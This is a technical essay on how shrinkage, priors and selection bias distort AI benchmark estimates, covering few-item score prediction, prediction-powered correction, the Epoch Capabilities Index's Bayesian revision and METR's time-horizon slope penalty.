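Reporting the best checkpoint's score biases the estimate upward, the opposite of averaging. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a team that chose checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. When the team retested them on 500 questions, the top scores fell by 7 to 11 points. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points for a model that scores near 50%, so luck could explain the whole drop. The version that had looked best was still the best of its family, but with a much smaller lead.

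An average avoids most of this problem if the evaluator fixes the window in advance. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) instead starts with the last ten checkpoints and keeps moving the window back by one as long as the final success rate is more than 2% below the mean of the nine before it. Because this rule discards low final scores but never high ones, it raises the average, though only by about 0.05 points if the true level is flat and the noise is 2 points. The larger risk is a real decline in performance, because the window then moves back past the decline and the reported level describes an earlier, better model.

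## Predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions

Running a large model on a whole benchmark can be expensive. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt note in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) that one model with 176 billion parameters took 4,200 GPU hours on HELM, a collection of tests. To save money, evaluators can run a new model on 50 or 100 items and use earlier models' results to predict its full score. This pulls the estimate toward the earlier models' pattern of right and wrong answers. The prediction works well if the new model resembles them but can be far off if the new model is better than all of them.

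### Three ways to predict the missing results

The most direct way to predict a full score is regression. The evaluator fits an equation that predicts earlier models' known full scores from their results on a fixed subset of items, then applies it to the new model's results on the same subset. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that several more elaborate methods improve when a regression replaces their prediction step.

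Regression shrinks scores even without a penalty. Suppose the earlier models' full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their subset scores scatter around the full scores with a standard deviation of 7 points. The slope of the best-fitting line then follows the earlier formula for the best retained weight:

slope = 10² / (10² + 7²) = 0.67

For a new model with a true score of 80%, the prediction averages 50 + 0.67 × 30 = 70%, which is ten points too low.

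The equation usually gives each item its own weight. With a few dozen earlier models and at least as many items, such an equation would mostly fit noise. Ridge regression therefore adds a penalty on the squared weights, which pulls the weights toward zero and the predictions further toward the earlier models' average. An item that no earlier model solved gets a weight of exactly zero because it did not distinguish those models, so solving it does not raise a new model's predicted score.

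In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's full score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,000 questions, from its answers to 100 selected questions. They first fitted the S-shaped curves of item response theory, described earlier, to previous models' answers. They then estimated the new model's ability from its 100 answers and used the curves to calculate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. The average error was under 2%.

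This method can estimate a higher ability for the new model than for any earlier model, but it assumes that the new model's pattern of strengths follows the curves. For example, half of a benchmark might be ordinary questions and half long calculations. Earlier models that solve 80% of the ordinary questions solve 40% of the calculations, while a new model solves 80% of both. If 80 of the 100 chosen questions are ordinary, the ability that best fits the new model's answers implies 87% on ordinary questions and 52% on calculations. The predicted score is then 70%, while the actual score is 80%.

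A second version of the method mixes the prediction with a weighted raw score on the chosen questions:

estimate = λ × raw score + (1 − λ) × predicted score

This is the shrinkage formula again, with the predicted score as the target and λ as the retained weight. Maia Polo and colleagues set λ from the variance of earlier models' results and a rough estimate of the prediction's bias. If the prediction is more biased than estimated for a new kind of model, λ will be too small.

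Predictions from item response theory can have high variance as well as this bias. Bowyer and colleagues cite a finding by Madaan and colleagues that the predictions vary a lot, which makes it harder to rank models correctly. A prediction for 14,000 questions still depends on the new model's answers to 100 of them.

Evaluators can also predict scores on whole benchmarks that they have not run. BenchPress, which *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes, fills the gaps in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two underlying factors account for most of the pattern in the table, so roughly:

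score = benchmark average + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The two a's describe the model and the two b's describe the benchmark. The evaluator estimates a model's a's from its existing benchmark scores, then calculates the missing scores. This method treats any strength or weakness outside the two factors as zero.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses a simpler method that shows where the shrinkage comes from. It measures scores in standard deviations from the earlier models' average. If a new model has taken one benchmark, its predicted score on another is:

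prediction = observed score × r / 1.01

Here r is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and the 0.01 comes from a small ridge penalty. With r = 0.8, a model that is three standard deviations above average on the first benchmark is predicted to be 2.4 above average on the second. If its true score there is also three above average, and one standard deviation is 15 points, the prediction is 9 points too low. Almost all of this error comes from the imperfect correlation rather than the penalty.

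The number of factors needed to describe a table of scores depends on what the table contains. Smola found that two factors explain 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU, while 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards need eight. BenchPress is unreliable for models with no close neighbour in its table. Its developers use disagreement between prediction methods as a warning sign, but methods that agree can still be wrong, because methods fitted to the same earlier models can share the same bias.

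Newer methods are more flexible. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) fills in missing entries with a neural network trained on artificial tables. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) can use answers from earlier models even if they answered different questions. Both papers measure the size of the prediction errors but not their direction, so their main results do not show whether the predicted scores are too low for strong models.

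### Models better than any seen before

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. In one test, they treated a random three quarters of the models as the earlier models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they treated the weaker half as the earlier models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases its best model yet. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average distance between the estimate and the full score, in percentage points.

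| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score on random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Few underlying factors | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory mixed with raw score | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
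| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, using ridge regression to predict the full score from 50 items reduced the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks. Ridge regression also did better than most methods that choose their items carefully, so the choice of items seems to matter less than the prediction step.

On stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the raw score. Most of the regression's error must be bias, because going from 50 to 200 items barely reduced it, while the raw score's error fell by more than half. The published errors are absolute values, so they do not show whether the predictions were too high or too low. They were very probably too low, because regression pulls predictions for strong models toward the average of weaker ones.

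Luck in the subset can explain only a small part of this. In the example above, 200 items would halve the scatter to 3.5 points, raise the slope to 0.89 and reduce the bias from 10 points to about 3. The penalty and the items that no earlier model had solved are more likely causes of the 11 points that remained.

Item response theory did much better on strong models, probably because its estimate of ability can go beyond the earlier models' range. Mixing in the raw score helped further, but the mix was still slightly worse than a raw score on random items. Bowyer and colleagues report the same pattern for their improved methods. On stronger models, a plain random sample beat every method except the corrected prediction. Their check is only partly independent because they used leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had processed.

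### Adding back the average error

The corrected prediction in the table is a version of augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method from survey and medical statistics. Prediction-powered inference, a recent relative, works in much the same way. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 items at random and run the new model on them. Say it solves 41, or 82%.
2. Predict the new model's result on all 1,000 items, using earlier models' results on each item. The predictions average 70%.
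3. Compare predictions with results on the 50 sampled items. The predictions there average 73%, so they are 9 points too low on average.
4. Add those 9 points to the 70%. The corrected score is 79%.

Subtracting 3 points from the raw score of 82% gives the same answer, because the predictions suggest that the sample was 3 points easier than the whole benchmark.

The correction removes the bias because the 50 items are a random sample, so on average the error on them equals the error on all 1,000. If every prediction were ten points lower, step 2 would give 60% and step 3 would add 19 points instead of 9, so the answer would still be 79%. The correction doesn't work with hand-picked items like those of *tinyBenchmarks*, because their average error may differ from that of the rest. Fitting the prediction on the same items that measure its error also leaves a small bias, which shrinks as the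 sample grows. An evaluator can avoid this bias by fitting on one half of the sample and correcting on the other, then swapping the halves.

But the correction brings back variance, because the average error comes from only n items:

variance of the corrected score = variance of (result − prediction) / n

For the raw score, the numerator is the variance of the results. If the predictions are correctly scaled and have a correlation of ρ with the results, the corrected score has 1 − ρ² times the raw score's variance. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by 13%, and one of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor prediction reduces precision but adds no bias. Poor predictions can make the corrected score noisier than the raw score if the gaps between results and predictions vary more than the results do.

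On stronger models, Zhang and colleagues' corrected prediction beat the raw score on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but not by much. Its average error was 12.6% lower than the raw score's with 50 items and only 2.3% lower with 200. Running 100 random items instead of 50 reduced the raw score's error to 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 points for the corrected prediction with 50 items.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for similar models, three forms of regression had average errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for the raw score with 100. This does not quite support their conclusion that no method beats a random sample of twice the size, even on similar models. On stronger models, the conclusion holds for every method.

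### Bias and variance with few labels

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction in a setting where the model has already answered every question, but reliable marks, called labels, are expensive. The predictions come from another AI model that judges the answers, rather than from earlier models' results.

One of their tests used 500 MMLU questions and the small model Ministral 3B. It estimated how accuracy changes with question length, not one overall score. The researchers drew 100 random sets of labels and compared the estimate from each set with the curve from all 500 labels. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

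| Labels | Labels only | Judge's scores, uncorrected | All signals, uncorrected | All signals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The uncorrected prediction from the judge's scores had a mean squared error 3.4 times lower than labels alone with 50 labels and 1.8 times lower with 200. The corrected version builds on a richer prediction, which also uses comparisons with other models' answers, the model's stated confidence and the length of the question. Before correction, the richer prediction's error was 4.2 times lower than that of labels alone with 50 labels and 2.4 times lower with 200. Correction raised its error above that of labels alone with 50 labels, but the error remained lower with 200.

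The result at 50 labels is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the ratio of squared errors runs from 0.31 to 1.54. Across all 24 combinations of benchmark and model, the corrected version was about as good as labels alone with 50 labels and 1.5 times better with 200. The uncorrected version was 3.2 times better than labels alone with 50 labels and 2.0 times better with 200, so its lead over the corrected version shrank as labels were added.

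The uncorrected prediction sometimes lost its lead over labels alone as the number of labels grew. For a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on the same MMLU questions, it was 2.5 times better than labels alone with 50 labels, but its squared error was 37% higher with 200. The researchers also ran a simulation in which the most useful signal changed with question difficulty, which a single prediction formula could not capture. The uncorrected prediction from one judge had a typical error of about 11 points with both 500 and 1,500 labels. Over that range, the error fell from 4.6 to 2.8 points for labels alone and from 4.0 to 2.4 points for the corrected prediction.

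The method that Zhang, Lyu and colleagues propose, LACE, keeps the correction but shrinks a different quantity. In simplified form:

estimate = average label − β × (average signal on labelled items − average signal on all items)

The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed β leaves the expected score unchanged. LACE shrinks β toward zero with a ridge penalty, which moves the estimate toward the unbiased average of the labels. Too much shrinkage therefore reduces precision but does not bias the reported level. Because LACE estimates β from the same labels, a small bias can remain in small samples. With 50 labels, LACE's squared error was 5.4 times lower than that of labels alone, and it was the best method in every comparison on real benchmarks. The gain was about 2.1 times in simulations that also drew new questions each time.

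### When to use the biased prediction

If the prediction itself has little noise, it has a lower mean squared error than the corrected score when:

bias² < variance of (result − prediction) / n

For a model with a true score of 80% and predictions that correlate at 0.5 with its results, the variance on the right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12 per item. A prediction with a bias of 3 points is more accurate than the corrected score for samples of up to about 130 items, while one with a bias of 10 points is more accurate only up to 12 items.

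The evaluator does not know the bias in advance but can estimate it from the average error on the random sample. With 50 items, this estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can detect a bias of 10 points or more but will usually miss one of 3 points. With few items, the choice of estimator depends mostly on how similar the new model is to the earlier ones.

The uncorrected prediction suits a developer tracking many checkpoints of one training run on dozens of benchmarks, a use Bowyer and colleagues suggest. Full results from similar runs are often available, the bias is probably small, and much of it cancels when the developer compares neighbouring checkpoints. The uncorrected prediction also suits an evaluator who can collect only a few dozen labels and has already tested the judge on similar models.

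The simple regression from the start of this section is a poor choice for the first score of a model that may be better than all its predecessors, especially near a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 75% and the new model's true score is 80%. The regression would predict 70% on average and put the model below the limit about 86% of the time. The corrected score would put it below the limit about 15% of the time with 50 random items and 2% with 200.

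## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its change of method in 2026

Few AI models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model passes them, and many older models were never tested on the hard ones. The index predicts the missing results with a fitted curve, much as the methods above do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented the first version in October 2025, which put nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale.

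Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope, and the S-shaped curve joins them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the curve from item response theory, but Epoch applies it to the score on a whole benchmark instead of the result on one item. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

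Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same rise in score can mean very different gains in capability.

Epoch estimates all these numbers together. A model's index can therefore change when another model's results are added, even if its own results stay the same, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

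### The penalty in the first version

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The method estimated model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a ridge penalty with a strength of 0.1, which pulls the estimates toward zero.

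How far it pulls a model depends on the model's results. Suppose the benchmarks' curves are already known and a model has n scores. A small increase in capability raises each expected score p by g per unit, where g = slope × p(1 − p). For a penalty of strength λ, the retained weight is then about:

w = n g² / (n g² + λ)

w increases with the number of scores but is lower when they are near the ceiling. At an expected score of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475. Because g is squared, a score of 95% counts about 1/28 as much as a score of 50% on an equally steep benchmark. A strong new model often has few results, several of them close to 100%, so the penalty affects it more than most models.

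### What the anchors cancel

Write C for a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit. Its index is:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Sonnet)

If shrinkage multiplies every distance by the same w, then w is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, and the target cancels too. The first two rows of the table show this for raw capabilities of 1, 2 and 3.

| | Sonnet | GPT-5 | Newer model | Newer model's index |
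|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 170 |
| All three halved | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 170 |
| Newer model shrunk more | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 162 |
| GPT-5 shrunk more | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 180 |

Equal shrinkage changes only the units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the anchors change them back, whereas on an ordinary percentage scale it makes progress look slower. The scores alone cannot determine the units, because the curves would predict exactly the same scores if Epoch halved every capability and difficulty and doubled every slope. METR's time horizons are in minutes and have no such anchors, so a penalty in METR's fit can move every model's level.

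Anchoring does not correct for uneven shrinkage. In the third row, shrinkage leaves the newer model with 43% of its raw capability and the anchors with 50%, so the newer model's index falls by eight points. By the formula for w, this would happen if the anchors had 17 scores each and the newer model had 13 equally informative ones. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best index had been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so eight points are about seven months of progress. In the last row, too much shrinkage of GPT-5 narrows the gap between the anchors, which sets the scale of the index, and every model above GPT-5 then looks better than it is.

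The real penalty would shrink a well-tested model's estimate by far less than half. In Ho and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) has a raw capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65, so one raw unit is worth about 24 index points. If the penalty is simply 0.1 times the squared capability, a model as capable as GPT-5, tested on benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, would lose about 0.4 index points with ten scores near 50%. With only four scores, all at 95%, it would lose almost six. The second case is extreme, but it shows that the loss can be much larger when a model has few scores and they are close to 100%.

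Ho and colleagues think they also erred in the other direction by overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score so low on them that the results all lie on the flat part of the curve. If so, the first models to do well on such a benchmark may be rated too highly.

Small errors of this kind can affect whether a trend counts as an acceleration. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one bend to the best models and found growth of 0.352 raw units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. If uneven shrinkage had lowered the later slope by 3%, correcting it would have raised the ratio above 2. That would still have been weak evidence of an acceleration, because their method also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

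### The Bayesian version

Epoch replaced this method on 4 November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say the change was meant to provide better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to allow direct comparisons between models.

The error bars in Ho and colleagues' paper show how far one model's capability can move before the overall misfit grows by 5%. This is a reasonable check on how sensitive the fit is, but the 5% does not correspond to any particular probability. The new method produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI converts each set to the index scale and reports each model's average over the sets, called the posterior mean, with an interval that contains 90% of that model's values.

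One can compare two models by counting how often each is ahead. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some of the uncertainty is shared. If both models have a high index because of the same benchmark, and its difficulty turns out to be overestimated, both indices fall and the gap between them may hardly change.

Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they are fixed at exactly 130 and 150 in every set. Uncertainty about the distance between them is included in the other models' intervals. A 5% error in that distance moves a model at 170 by two points.

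The change to the priors, the method's starting assumptions, matters more for the reported level. Capabilities and difficulties now have flat priors, which treat every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale as equally likely, so they no longer pull the estimate for a model with few scores toward zero. Epoch still shrinks each benchmark's slope and noise level toward a typical value, using partial pooling like that in HiBayES. It estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels typically vary, and a benchmark with little data stays close to the typical value.

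Shrinking a benchmark's slope can still change a model's estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 90% puts a model 10.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If pooling lowers the slope to 0.17, the same score puts it 12.9 points above. Epoch holds the geometric mean of the slopes fixed, so some slopes must rise when others fall, but this does not prevent such changes for a model whose results come mostly from one or two benchmarks.

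In September 2026, Epoch AI still used the old method and scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Dropping a penalty that lowered the newest models' scores should, if anything, raise them. With the index rising 14 points a year, a one-point increase from the change in method would look like almost a month of extra progress.

The Bayesian fit does not correct another source of bias. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuilt version of the index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Epoch uses each model's best score on each benchmark. When a model has been tested in several settings, its best score tends to overstate its performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. Anchoring the scale to Sonnet and GPT-5 cancels this bias only if those two models were tested in as many settings as later models.

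### Perfect scores

With a flat prior, only the scores constrain a model's index, and scores near 100% constrain it poorly. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest private problems of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, gives an index of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. One more index point raises the expected score by about five percentage points at 50% but by only one at 95%, so the same noise in the score produces five times as much uncertainty in the index.

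The curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so no point on it corresponds to a score of 100%. Epoch's noise model also cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting, a step known as clipping. Scores of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% differ little in a benchmark table, but on the log-odds scale they are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2.

The table applies Epoch's formulas to one perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. It treats the difficulty, slope and noise as known, and sets the noise to the middle of Epoch's prior, which is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%. The last column assumes that the model's other results already place it at 160 with a standard error of 1.2 points. Four scores of about 80% on equally steep benchmarks would give that precision.

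| Clip 100% to | Index from this score alone | Index with the other results |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 165.5 | 160.3 |
| 99.9% | 169.4 | 160.8 |
| 99.99% | 171.6 | 161.3 |

Based on the perfect score alone, the 90% interval with Epoch's clipping runs from about 162 to 181. The most likely value is below 167, but Epoch reports the mean, which is more than two points higher because it also takes into account many less likely values far above.

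When other results also constrain the model's index score, each extra nine moves it by only about half a point. That is still a quarter of the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and the score of a model with several perfect results on hard benchmarks would move further. Epoch limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so no index score is based entirely on near-perfect results.

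On easy benchmarks, clipping has the opposite effect. Suppose the same model also gets 100% on a benchmark of difficulty 110, where the curve predicts 99.997%. Epoch enters the result as 99.9%, which is below the prediction, so the model's index falls by 0.3 points even though it made no mistakes. With this amount of noise, a perfect score lowers a model's index whenever its expected score is above about 99%. Whether clipping makes the index too high or too low therefore depends on which benchmarks the model has mastered.

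Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* on 17 November, less than two weeks after the change. The full index can differ in sensitivity from the example, because clipped scores in the full index also affect the slopes and noise levels, which in turn affect the estimates for every other model on the same benchmark.

A prior that is flat on the capability scale is far from flat on the score scale. For a benchmark of average difficulty and a raw slope of 1, only about 4% of the capability range from −50 to 50 gives an expected score between 10% and 90%. Before any results are seen, the prior therefore implies that a model will almost certainly either fail nearly everything or pass nearly everything. A bell-curve prior centred on earlier models would be more realistic and would lower the estimate for a model with many perfect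 scores. It would also lower the estimate for a model that really was far better than earlier ones, a bias that the flat prior avoids. Under either prior, a benchmark that every model passes cannot show how good the best model is, and measuring that requires a harder benchmark.

### Expecting each release to be better

Unlike Epoch's version, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version makes an assumption about how capability changes with release date, because it estimates more from the data. It estimates four capabilities for each model instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-and-answer tests. It also includes groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers. Only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker with a benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker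 has about six scores.

With so little data, many different sets of axes explained the scores equally well, and repeated fits gave different answers. The Policy Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that some human groups have a fixed order, so that experts, for example, are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. The second is a soft prior that each release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, will be better than the one before. The expected gain grows with the time between releases, but strong enough data can still show a decline.

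Suppose a model comes out five months after a predecessor at 160 on Epoch's index, and the prior for its gain has a mean of six points and a standard deviation of three. If the level implied by the new model's own scores also has a standard error of three points, the estimate is halfway between that level and 166.

| True capability of the new model | Average reported capability |
|---|---|
| 160 (no gain) | 163 |
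| 166 (the expected gain) | 166 |
| 172 (twice the expected gain) | 169 |

Shrinking scores toward a rising trend line makes both failures and breakthroughs look like ordinary progress. It raises the scores of models below the line and lowers those of models above it, just as shrinking toward a group average does with models below and above the average. An evaluator who uses these scores to test whether progress has continued has already partly assumed that it has.

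But the priors made the fit usable. The runs all agreed on the four axes only when the fit included both priors, and even then four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently. On scores left out of the fit, the final version's predictive score was about 107 points better than without the priors, with an uncertainty of 18. This is good evidence that the priors help on average for the kinds of results that exist.

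Held-out scores cannot test the prior where nobody has run the benchmark. The eight benchmarks that most purely define the legacy axis have no results for any model released after mid-2024. The Policy Lab acknowledges that recent models' positions on that axis come from the prior, and it leaves the axis out of its forecasts. It forecasts the other axes mainly from models whose capability is well estimated, but it also includes selected frontier releases that do not meet that standard, and the prior affects their estimates most.

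### Shrinking the slopes

Shrinkage of slopes is easier to defend. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure things such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. They fitted a difficulty and a slope for each of 5,067 items. That is about 26 items per model, whereas human tests usually have far more people than questions.

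That shortage makes slopes unstable. Suppose all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it. The steeper the curve, the better it fits this pattern, so without a prior the estimated slope keeps growing. A slightly different group of models might include one exception, and the slope would then be modest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a prior on the slopes to stop this, and another on a quantity related to the items' difficulty.

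To check the result, they randomly split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half and looked at the same items in the second half. The figures are averages over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Share of slope kept, no prior | Share of slope kept, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

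This is the winner's curse again, applied to items instead of models. It matters because people who build short tests look for steep items, which separate strong models from weak ones most sharply. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly proportional to one over the slope, so someone who chose AdvBench's 25 steepest items without a prior would expect the short test to be about 3.6 times as precise as it is. With the priors the factor is about 1.5, so even the shrunken slope estimates for the chosen items are too high.

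The two halves can agree even when the slopes are wrong. A prior strong enough to make every slope equal would score 100% on this check and would be useless for choosing items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes within each benchmark differ by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests reject equal slopes on all eight benchmarks. The priors also left most items' values unchanged.

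Shrinking slopes can even reduce the bias in the reported level. Suppose an item's true slope is 1 and a model passes it 80% of the time, which puts the model's ability 1.4 units above the item's difficulty. If the fitted slope is 3.6, the same success rate implies an ability only 0.4 units above. Slopes that are too steep therefore pull the estimated abilities toward the items' difficulty, much as shrinking the abilities directly would. A prior that lowers those slopes spreads the estimates out again.

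## The penalty that shifted METR's time horizons

Slopes that are too shallow instead push a model's estimated ability away from the difficulty of the items. This happened to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty that flattened every model's curve. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

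### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the AI takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

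The suite behind most of the published horizons has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate instead. The fit treats all these lengths as exact, although they contain errors that the next section discusses.

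Each AI model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits the familiar S-shaped curve, with the human time t in place of an estimated difficulty:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Each model has its own h and β. A task of length h has a predicted success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.8, halving the length of a task raises the success rate from 50% to 64%. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

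horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 0.8, it is a little over a sixth of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth. The two horizons are therefore not separate measurements. In a January 2026 note, METR warned that a model can get a lower 80% horizon by improving on tasks it solves only a fifth of the time, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. METR kept the curve partly because people can understand it and partly because it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

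The procedure finds h and β by maximising the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed passes and failures are under the curve. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits a separate curve for each model.

### Why a flatter curve moves the horizon

The old procedure maximised a different quantity:

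C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is the penalty, and a larger C makes it matter less. METR has raised C from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the term in the code but removes its practical effect.

The penalty applied only to the slope. For any given slope, the procedure still chose the h that made the average predicted success rate equal the average observed one. Flattening the curve therefore rotated it around a point within the range of task lengths. A strong model passes most of the suite, so this point lies above 50%, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

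Suppose the data fix a strong model's success rate on 3-hour tasks at 73%, which is a log-odds of 1. The curve reaches 50% when the log-odds fall to 0, which requires an increase of 1/β in ln t, so the 50% horizon is 3 × e^(1/β) hours. The table shows how the horizon changes for this model and two other invented ones when the slope β falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

| Success rate fixed by the data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
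|---|---|---|
| Strong model: 73% on 3-hour tasks | 10.5 → 12.5 hours | 1.85 → 1.73 hours |
| Middling model: 50% on 30-minute tasks | 30 → 30 minutes | 5.3 → 4.1 minutes |
| Weak model: 27% on 10-minute tasks | 2.9 → 2.4 minutes | 30 → 20 seconds |

METR describes this pattern. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on models in between, and it generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction changed the 80% horizons of earlier models more than those of recent ones. In the table, the weak model's 80% horizon falls by a third, while the strong model's falls by only 7% because its turning point is already close to 80%.

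The penalty shrank the slopes, not the horizons, toward zero, and this spread the horizons apart. If it had been strong enough to make the slope zero, a model's success rate would have been the same at every task length, and any model that passed more than half of the suite would have had an infinite 50% horizon. The penalty made strong models look stronger and progress look faster, whereas most of the methods in earlier sections do the reverse.

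### Zero or the average as the target

Zero is a strange target for the slope because it describes an AI that is as likely to succeed on a ten-hour task as on a ten-second one. METR concedes that pulling slopes toward zero "was not well motivated" but thought it might make sense to pull them toward their average.

The choice of shrinkage target can reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose three models have fitted slopes of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the retained weight is 0.9. Shrinking toward zero lowers the slopes to 0.54, 0.72 and 0.90, while shrinking toward their average gives 0.62, 0.80 and 0.98. If the first model succeeds on 73% of 3-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 15.9 hours before shrinkage, 19.1 hours after shrinking toward zero, and 15.1 hours after shrinking toward the average.

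METR tested the idea by predicting results that it had left out of the fit. For each AI model and each family of tasks, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts on that family, then compared the predicted results with the real ones. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so alike that the result on one reveals the result on another.

The predictions kept improving as METR pulled the slopes harder toward their average. They were best, on both squared error and log-likelihood, in the limiting case where all models share a single slope. In James–Stein terms, the best retained weight for the slopes was zero. Models may still have different slopes, but with about 80 families of tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The mistake was therefore in the target the slopes were pulled toward, since a much stronger pull toward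 the average would have improved the predictions.

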